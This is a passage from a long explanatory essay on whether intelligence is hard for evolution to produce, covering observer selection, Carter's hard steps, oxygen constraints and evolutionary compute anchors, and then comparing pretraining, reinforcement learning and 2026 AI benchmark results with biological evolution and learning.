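The bias also applies to everything that human intelligence depended on. The origin of life, complex cells and nerve cells must all appear in our past, however improbable they were. The bias does not apply to traits outside our ancestry. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Bats evolved it on Earth, which is 100 times as probable if the figure is 100%, so we should now favour that figure by 100 to 1.

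### Reasoning as a random observer

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence is also evidence that, other things equal, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

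Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Each person knows the rules and then learns that their room is one of the first ten.

| | Probability of heads before learning the room number | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
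| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

With SSA alone, the low number is strong evidence for heads, because everyone would have a low number after heads but only 1% of people would after tails. With SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people, and the low number then cancels that advantage.

Suppose that the universe has a trillion planets with life. If intelligence evolves on half of them, there are 500 billion civilisations, and if it evolves on one in a million, there are a million. SSA does not favour either hypothesis, because in both cases every civilisation finds that it evolved. SIA favours the first by 500,000 to 1. With Shulman and Bostrom's odds of one in 10^1000, SIA favours easy intelligence so strongly that contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

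However, SIA favours worlds with many observers in our situation, who live on an old planet and see no sign of aliens, rather than worlds where intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence always arose quickly, civilisations like ours would be a small minority, and an earlier one might have settled the Earth before humans could evolve. SIA therefore fits better with worlds where intelligence usually takes a few billion years to evolve and civilisations seldom spread. It also has implications that many people reject. For example, under SIA, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one.

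People who accept SIA can therefore accept the second premise with almost no evidence from biology. Everyone else needs evidence undistorted by the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom look for it in the timing of human evolution and in abilities that evolved more than once.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligence probably evolves on few planets. It took nearly 5 billion years to appear on Earth, about half the 10 billion years that the Sun's hydrogen fuel lasts. Carter saw no reason to expect these timescales to be similar, because the biological processes that produce intelligence have no obvious connection with the physics of stars. If intelligence typically took far less time than the Sun's lifetime, we would probably find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically took far more, most planets would never produce it, but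 any that did would have to do so before their star failed. Carter therefore thought the second possibility more likely, and inferred that human evolution had included one or two hard steps, transitions so improbable that they would usually not happen in the time available on a planet.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, sets out the mathematics. Suppose that *n* hard steps must occur in order within a habitable window of length *T*, and that each has a tiny, constant chance per year. On the rare planets that complete them all, the average time of step number *r* is

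*rT*/(*n* + 1)

No part of the window is more favourable than any other, so the steps fall like *n* points dropped at random on a line, dividing it into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length. The last stretch is the time between the final step and the end of the window, so on average a planet has *T*/(*n* + 1) left when intelligence appears.

Later climate research shortened the estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable. The Sun is growing brighter and may make the planet too hot for life in about a billion years. If *T* is 6 billion years and 5 billion have passed, five hard steps match the remaining time exactly, because the expected time left after them is 6/(5 + 1) = 1 billion years. The chance that at least a billion years remain after *n* steps is (5/6)^*n*.

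| Number of hard steps | Average time left | Chance of at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 billion years | 83% |
| 2 | 2 billion years | 69% |
| 5 | 1 billion years | 40% |
| 10 | 550 million years | 16% |
| 20 | 290 million years | 3% |

The timing is therefore strong evidence against 20 hard steps but doesn't help much in choosing between two and eight. Carter prefers five, or six if life began on Mars and reached the Earth later. His six suggested steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. The datable steps are 0.6 to 1.3 billion years apart, which is roughly the even spacing that the model predicts.

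The spacing of the steps does not show how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Three of the locks would normally take one hour, ten hours and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, these three locks take about the same time on average, because anyone who spent much longer on one of them would have run out of time. Replacing the 100-hour lock with one that normally takes a million years would make success far rarer but would barely change the times of those who succeeded.

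Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the 6 million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees' probably contained at most one hard step, which is the model's most useful consequence for AI. Suppose that five hard steps led to humans and that the fifth has only just occurred. The other four then fell at random over 5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in those 6 million years is about 0.5%. A long series of lucky accidents between ape and human is therefore unlikely, but a single accident, however improbable, remains possible.

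The model also leaves out one kind of bad luck. An early nervous system that could never lead to human-level intelligence might spread quickly and prevent others from evolving. If this happened on most planets with life, intelligence would be rare, but its timing on the planets where it did evolve would look normal.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he could not think of anything that would have delayed it for billions of years. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that the Earth itself is an obvious possible cause of the delay. They propose that each major transition had to wait for suitable conditions and then happened fairly readily, so there need not have been any hard steps.

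Oxygen is their main example. The early atmosphere had almost none, and oxygen built up in stages after bacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases it.

| Transition | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with nuclei | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but after the first rise in oxygen |
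| Humans | 53–59% | About 400 million years ago |

On these figures, people could not have lived on the Earth for the first 91% of its history. Open fires, and so any industry based on burning fuel, need even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level. If the Earth became habitable for humans 400 million years ago and stays so for another billion years, humans arrived less than a third of the way through that window. The chance of completing five hard steps so early in the window would be about 0.2%, but such an early arrival would be unsurprising if there were only one hard step or none.

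Mills and colleagues also have to explain why the proposed hard steps seem to have happened only once, since biologists usually infer that a unique event was improbable. They suggest that other lineages may have made the same transitions and died out. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria just once, over a billion years ago. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired it separately 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with over 500,000 species of land plant, so if this lineage had arisen and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about it.

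The first lineage to make a transition may also prevent others from following. Established photosynthesisers could have outcompeted newcomers whose chemistry was still imperfect. Living things can also destroy the conditions they arose in. They filled the air with oxygen, which would disrupt the chemistry that probably gave rise to life. Human-level intelligence may be unique for a similar reason, if our ancestors helped drive the Neanderthals and other hominins to extinction.

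These possibilities weaken the inference from "it happened once" to "it was improbable", but they do not show that any transition was likely. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that they have not falsified the hard-steps model. The main dispute is over why oxygen rose when it did. Their paper cites models in which oxygen reaches modern levels with time alone once the right kind of photosynthesis exists. Carter had considered the oxygen problem and preferred to attribute the rise to evolutionary steps that were themselves hard, in which case its timing depended on improbable biological events.

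Observations of other planets could eventually help show how hard these steps were. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if none of the steps was hard, but rare if photosynthesis was a hard step.

The result matters less for AI than for the search for aliens, because engineers can use mains electricity and don't have to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. Even if the origin of life was extremely improbable, machine intelligence could still be fairly easy to build, provided the path from the first nervous systems to human minds was not also hard.

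### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect does not guarantee that an ability evolved again outside our own ancestry, so when one did, that is evidence that evolving it was manageable. Shulman and Bostrom rely on the octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. A crow named Betty also made a tool, bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

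Similar behaviour could still depend on brain circuits that birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor. Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined this possibility. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in the forebrains of chicks, geckos and mice. The finished circuits do similar work in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain. The team concluded that birds and mammals had evolved this kind of sensory processing separately. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared the forebrain cell types of chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds and the other animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, but many types of excitatory neuron, which activate other neurons, had diverged.

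Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved complex circuits independently, but partly from inherited components. This is good evidence that evolving advanced sensory processing after their last common ancestor did not require extraordinary luck. It is less direct evidence about reasoning, and no evidence about the origin of the neuron, which all these animals share. An obscure feature of the common ancestor might also have made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had.

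In slides on the same argument, Shulman lists what could still be true if octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved intelligence fairly easily. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve too, or there may be a hard step between such animals and humans. Or their distant common ancestor may, by great luck, have had a type of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. A crow's intelligence might, like Deep Blue's skill at chess, depend on methods that do not easily extend to other problems.

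In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus expects learning, tool use and social problem-solving to be common wherever complex life exists, because they have evolved repeatedly on Earth. But she sees no tendency for such skills to grow into anything like a human mind, and she thinks that step is rare. Selection matches each skill to an animal's way of life, and a species may lose a skill it no longer needs. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own by very slight differences, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young.

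Dornhaus doubts that ordinary benefits to survival and reproduction can explain the human brain. Like Geoffrey Miller, she suggests that it grew through mate choice. If so, human-like minds may be as rare in the galaxy as peacocks' tails are among birds. The early growth of children's brains counts against this explanation, but even without mate choice, human-like minds would be rare if they needed an unusual combination of diet, parental care and culture.

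Her argument weakens the case for AI much less than it weakens hopes of meeting aliens. A trait can be rare because evolution seldom finds a workable design, or because the trait's benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks. Only the first explanation suggests that AI would be hard to build, since engineers can reward intelligence directly and supply as much energy as they can afford. One success in half a billion years of animals with brains fits either explanation. But cleverness up to the level of crows and octopuses evolved repeatedly, and recent history contains few hard steps, which somewhat favours the second.

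### How much computation evolution used

Even if intelligence was not hard for evolution, repeating the process might take an impractical amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the amount by counting neurons, on the assumption that a programmer would have to simulate an animal's brain to find out how well it performs:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total.
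2. Adding fish, birds, mammals and other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
3. Nervous systems have existed for up to a billion years. To repeat that in one year, a computer would have to run 10^9 times as fast as life did, and so simulate the equivalent of 10^34 neurons at once.
4. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. More abstract models might take as few as one, and highly detailed ones about 10^10.

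They give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their steps, but the lower one should be 10^34, because 10^34 neurons at one operation per second each would need that many. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. They expected computers to become ten times as fast every 6.7 years, which would bring the fastest to about 10^31 after a century. They concluded that a century of progress would not be enough, which is clearly right for the corrected range but borderline for the range they printed.

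Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She compared several biological quantities with the computation needed to train such a system and called them anchors. The evolution anchor is the largest. As Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set it out, she assumed an average of 10^21 animals alive at once, each performing as much computation as a nematode worm, over a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds:

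10^21 × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Cotra's figure is a total and Shulman and Bostrom's is a rate, so the rate must be multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year before the two can be compared. The corrected lower figure of 10^34 operations per second then gives about 3 × 10^41 operations, very close to Cotra's total. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both estimates use models of neurons that need little computation, and Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed model would make the total ten billion times larger.

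Both estimates also count only the computation done by brains and leave out their environment, which a simulation of evolution would have to compute too. Sempere (2022) raises this objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Ahuja and Schmidt record his figures for the extra computation as ranging from 5 × 10^27 FLOP to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which would hardly change the total. But simulating every molecule on Earth might take 10^60 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary, since an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might produce it sooner than a faithful copy of the Cambrian sea would.

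Ahuja and Schmidt started instead from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. If living things had turned all of it into computation as efficiently as a human body does, the total would be about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They intended this as an upper limit, and it is lower than Cotra's figure, so her estimate may already be too high. They also report that allowing for the observation selection effect might raise the anchor by up to a factor of a million, to 10^47 FLOP. If human evolution depended on luck, a programmer might have to simulate many planets before one produced intelligence.

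Companies have trained AI systems with far less computation. Epoch AI, which tracks the computation used in AI, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Developers rarely publish such figures, and later systems may have used more. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 estimate. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of leading AI chips, that much computation would take about 10^29 joules, more than 100 million times the energy the world uses in a year.

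The gap is too large for anything like present hardware to repeat evolution neuron by neuron, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on finding shortcuts. Many probably exist, because evolution is a very inefficient way of producing intelligence. Much of its selective power goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it favours a cleverer animal only if the cleverness improves its reproductive success overall. Engineers could avoid all this, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether doing so would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, a range that runs from leaving the project hopeless to making it easy.

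The gap is much weaker evidence of how far engineers are from AGI, because it measures total computation rather than useful computation. Cotra's 10^41 operations left at most 6 × 10^9 bits in the human genome, or more than 10^31 operations for every bit. She also included a lifetime anchor, the computation one human brain performs as it matures. At 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the brain, 30 years come to about 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used some 500 times as much. Neither anchor is a fair comparison by itself. A child's brain starts with a design that selection refined over hundreds of millions of years, while an artificial network starts with a design made by engineers and learns from text that people have written.

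## The route machine learning has taken

Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by designing a network, training it to predict human writing, and then rewarding it for completing tasks. They did not simulate evolution or leave an agent to learn everything by trial and error. Nothing in biology follows quite this order, and researchers disagree about which part of natural history the method resembles.

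### From text to tasks to tools

Pretraining compresses text severely. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview from October 2025 with the AI researcher of that name, takes the example of Llama 3. Meta trained this model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each of its 70 billion weights takes 16 bits, it stores

70 × 10^9 × 16 bits / (15 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 0.07 bits per token

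The model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token of the text it is currently reading, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights store for each token of training text. Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the current text to working memory.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) lists the stages that usually follow. In supervised learning, the network imitates example answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task many times. If three of 16 attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer, training makes the steps in those three more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's leading model of September 2026 as a product of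 pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a system act as people intend).

Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, but it can still adapt to what it reads, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after seeing several pairs of numbers that lie on a line, it can predict the next pair. A surrounding program, called a harness, lets the model use tools such as a web browser and may store notes for it.

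The later stages have fairly clear counterparts in biology, but pretraining is harder to match. Reinforcement learning resembles the trial-and-error learning that dopamine supports in animals. A model with tools and notes resembles Dennett's Gregorian creatures, which think better by using tools that others designed.

### What pretraining corresponds to

| | What changes | What drives the change | What passes on |
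|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes in a population | Differences in reproduction | A genome of at most 750 megabytes |
| Learning in one lifetime | Connections in one brain | Prediction errors, reward, teaching | Nothing, unless others copy it |
| Culture | Knowledge in a community | Copying and improvement | Words, techniques, records |
| Pretraining | Weights in one network | Errors in predicting text | Every weight, copied exactly |

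Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" in an essay reposted by MarketNews, because it gives a network a usable starting point, as inheritance does for an animal. He learned the need for one at OpenAI, where he worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents started with too little knowledge to succeed, so they got hardly any reward to learn from. If a task takes ten correct clicks in a row, each from 100 options, random clicking succeeds once in 10^20 attempts. A network that has read enough to choose each click correctly half the time succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, which is frequently enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

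Patel objects that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a network the knowledge itself. The difference in size supports his objection. At 16 bits each, Llama 3's weights take up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as the human genome can hold, so a model has no equivalent of the genomic bottleneck to force it to leave out particular facts. Karpathy partly agrees. He thinks pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds circuits for learning and problem-solving. He suspects models rely too much on the knowledge, and would like to remove some of it and keep the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core".

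Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, tried to produce the ability to learn without the knowledge. They pretrained a model with 300 million weights on 150 billion symbols, none of which came from a real language. The method works as follows:

1. For each training sequence, the computer creates a new random program in which a few dozen hidden quantities affect one another. Most change at every step, and others only at every second, fourth or eighth step or more slowly still.
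2. At each step, the program checks whether each of eight quantities is high or low, and outputs one of 2^8, or 256, symbols.
3. The model predicts the next symbol. It never sees the same program twice, so it can improve only by getting better at working out an unfamiliar program from its output.

The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in six languages. After a million bytes of context, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, compared with 8 for a uniform guess. It also learned from examples to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. It was right 97% of the time when one number was twice the other, but only 68% when their ratio was 14 to 15. Young children's sense of number shows a similar pattern.

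The model learned to predict these languages, which is much less than understanding them. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose the settings for the random programs according to how well the trained models handled real language, so the experiment did use some information about real language. But this makes it more like evolution, since the models learned in an inner loop under conditions set by an outer one. In ordinary pretraining, the same text supplies both the facts and the practice at learning.

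Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares pretraining with a lifetime of learning. It relies on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Predicting the next token is a close analogue. On this view, AI companies play the role of evolution by choosing the network design and the learning method. Selection may also act between models. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, applies evolutionary theory to lineages of models only if they show heredity, variation and selection, much as Lewontin required. Training a single network does not meet those conditions, because there is no population in which some networks leave more descendants than others.

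Pretraining differs from the way children learn. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich note that a child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, while a modern language model trains on tens of trillions, about a million times as many. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) adds that models learn from a fixed body of text, whereas children learn by interacting with other people and their surroundings. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that children can also choose what to learn by exploring and asking questions.

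The third comparison, with culture, is strongest for content. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) describes large models as imitation engines and as a new phase in the history of cultural technologies, which store and organise what people know. A model can reproduce the procedure for making bitter manioc safe to eat without discovering it by trial and error, just as a child can learn it from an elder. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) questions whether pretraining is true imitation in Tomasello's sense, and suggests that it may be closer to emulation, which means reproducing a result without understanding what the other person was trying to do. A model in training also has no teacher who can notice its mistakes and adapt the lesson.

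Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities grew suddenly once culture preserved much more of what each generation had learned. AI training already retains what earlier people and models produced, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump. His argument supports Christiano's side of the dispute about sudden progress. Karpathy said in the interview that language models benefit from human culture but have none of their own, since no model writes a book for other models to read and build on.

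Pretraining is most like evolution in its role, which is to prepare a learner for later experience. Its mechanism is closer to learning in one brain, because it adjusts connections directly in response to errors. Its content comes almost entirely from human culture, which helps explain why models know so much about subjects that people have written about.

### Learning from people or from experience

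Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough* and won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, believes this route starts in the wrong place. In 2025 he and David Silver published "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Its thesis, as Sutton (2025) presented it in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, is that AI should move beyond human data to systems that learn through their own interactions and observations.

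Sutton explained his reasons to Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). An agent receives a stream of sensations and rewards and responds with actions. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action, so it can test its knowledge at any moment and keep correcting it throughout its life. A language model learns what people said in various situations. When it is in use, its weights don't change in response to what happens after it says something. It also has no goal in the world, so in his view nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. He concludes that pretraining cannot supply prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be a first guess that can turn out to be true or false.

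Patel replied that a model does predict something, the next token, and does learn from its errors in training. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, and that predicting it is different from predicting how the world will respond. Dalla Riva's theorem helps to show how much the two differ. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be wet or dry, and a passage always continues with "umbrella" if it is wet and "sunglasses" if it is dry. If earlier text has revealed the weather, a model that tracks it can predict the word with certainty, while a model that ignores it loses one bit per prediction. If the weather never affects the text, ignoring it loses nothing. The best possible text predictor therefore has to preserve exactly those differences in the world that affect its training text. This counts against Sutton's claim that mimicking people involves no model of the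 world, but the theorem describes an ideal predictor and does not guarantee that training will produce one.

Sutton's argument about goals is also weaker once reinforcement learning follows pretraining. A reward for correct proofs makes some answers better than others, and what the network learned from text is then a first guess that can be right or wrong. Patel cited models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such systems have a goal, but said that mathematics is more like planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

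Sutton also denied that children begin by imitating, because infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown which muscles to use. Researchers have not found reliable imitation in newborns, which supports him, but older children do learn skills such as manioc processing by imitation. When Patel raised Henrich's work on such skills, Sutton accepted it but called culture a small addition to the learning that humans share with other animals. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

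Sutton's prediction rests on what he calls the bitter lesson: general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge. The Go program AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero surpassed it after learning only from games against itself. Sutton grants that starting with human knowledge isn't necessarily harmful in principle, but says that in practice researchers have always become attached to it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

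Karpathy replies that animals don't start from scratch either. A newborn zebra, for example, runs after its mother within minutes. Much of what looks like learning in young animals may be the brain maturing. Sutton's ideal of a single algorithm that learns everything from experience therefore leaves out evolution, the outer loop that prepared animals to learn. Nobody knows how to rerun that loop, and imitating internet documents is a practical substitute. Karpathy expects the result to be a different kind of mind from an animal's, and calls it a "ghost."

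In *The space of minds*, Karpathy explains why such a mind would have uneven abilities. An animal faces many different tasks, and failing at any one of them may kill it. A language model is under pressure to imitate text, solve the problems in its training and please users. It could miscount the letters in "strawberry" and still be useful, so training left weaknesses that natural selection would have removed in an animal.

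The strongest systems of 2026 learned from people first and from reward afterwards, which supports Karpathy's view of how to get started but does not refute Sutton's longer-term prediction. A game has a simulator that can play millions of rounds, but nobody has a comparable simulator for most human work, so learning from experience may take longer to overtake human data there.

### Moravec's paradox

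Computers do well at some things people find hard and badly at some things any toddler can do. Hans Moravec discussed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988), where he pointed out that it was easier to make a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with effort, but it may be simpler than it feels.

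Machines acquired abilities in an order that only partly matches Bennett's five steps. Computers did arithmetic in the 1940s. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by temporal-difference learning in the early 1990s, and AlphaGo combined learning with simulated play in 2016. Fluent language came a few years later, and important results in research mathematics later still. Machines therefore had trial-and-error learning and planning before language, as Bennett's animals did, but only in narrow settings. Reliable movement in the physical world, which animals needed at the first step, came late.

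Self-driving cars show how far a demonstration can be from a reliable skill. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and that he had a faultless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. In October 2025 he still considered the problem unsolved, because fleets were small and people supervised the cars remotely. He describes progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. A system that handles 99.9% of minutes correctly still fails about once every 17 hours of driving.

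Household robots were at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. These examples describe the gap in 2025, and robotics is changing quickly.

Moravec's explanation does not fit language well. Language evolved recently, yet programmers struggled with it for half a century. It became tractable once developers could train large networks on trillions of written words. Nobody has recorded the muscle commands for a comparable amount of cooking or climbing. Robots also learn slowly in real time and can break things, whereas a program can try thousands of proofs at once. The supply of data and the consequences of failure therefore explain the order in which machines gained these abilities at least as well as the age of each ability does.

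### How general the systems of 2026 are

A model could do well on familiar tasks because its training covered something similar, so the best tests of generality use tasks that nobody has written about. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, appeared in March 2026 and consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists four abilities the test measures: exploring, building a model of the game, identifying the goal, and planning how to reach it.

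The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level that a system completes, it scores

(human actions / AI actions)^2

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If the person needed ten actions and the system needed 100, the system scores 1% for that level. People with no experience of the games solved all 135 environments, while every leading model tested at the launch scored below 1%.

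| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last two columns differ in what a model retains from earlier turns. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse previous work.

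Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as much of the press did, because the two models had different set-ups. The like-for-like rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

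It is less clear which figure better represents the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for settings that retain reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, while a harness made for the benchmark is not. The distinction is sensible because a harness made for the benchmark may contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

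Training may also make the games less novel. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Before making a move, it stated the hidden rules of one game built from common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This suggests that part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice with that kind of game. A gain from practice would be a poor measure of intelligence by Chollet's definition.

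Later results also came from smaller teams. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, scoring 72.56% with a system that can run offline. He attributes the year's gains partly to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a task while working on it.

Models had improved even faster at mathematics. In July, Sol's low score in the standard harness led Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, to ask how a model that could work on open problems in mathematics could fail at games that most people find easy. OpenAI credits Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. The conjecture says that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any single line is removed, one can choose a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set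 of research-level problems. These are the company's own claims, but other mathematicians can check a proof.

Such results also bear on whether models can add to human culture. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes Tomasello's image of cumulative culture as a "ratchet" and asks whether a model could explain a new strategy well enough for people to learn from it. A model would meet this standard if it produced a proof that mathematicians could follow and extend, rather than only a correct answer.

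Evidence from longer tasks is harder to compare with human ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Completing half of a set of well-defined software tasks is a much lower standard than doing a job reliably. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents still could not do the work of an employee or intern and might need a decade to do so. By June 2026, in a comment on Claude Fable 5 reproduced by Simon Willison, he wrote that people could ask for almost any software and run giant research projects. This is one expert's impression, though he had earlier been cautious.

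### Bodies, ancestors and survival

These results weaken the claim that a system needs a body of its own to reason generally. Astra has never handled an object, yet it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and help with open problems in mathematics. Gwern notes that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, despite receiving much less sensory information. But people with bodies wrote the text that models learn from, so the results do not show that intelligence could have arisen without bodies. Dalla Riva also notes that text may not distinguish some states of the world that an agent with other senses could tell apart. A model trained only on text would have no reason to learn those differences.

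Similarly, an evolutionary history is unnecessary only in a limited sense. These systems did not descend from simulated animals, but their designers and training data came from a species that evolved. They also solve problems without having to find food or avoid death, which counts against the idea that general ability requires survival needs. Lee could still deny that they are intelligent, because he defines intelligence by self-replication, and test scores cannot settle a dispute about a definition.

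Machines can now do research mathematics without first matching Sutton's squirrel, so understanding animal intelligence was not a necessary step towards every advanced human ability. But a squirrel learns where it buried its nuts and keeps learning for the rest of its life. A language model can store such a fact in its notes, but its weights stay the same until its developers train it again. Training it on something new may also make it lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic interference. Sutton thinks continual learning is essential because the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for instance, has to learn what particular clients want.

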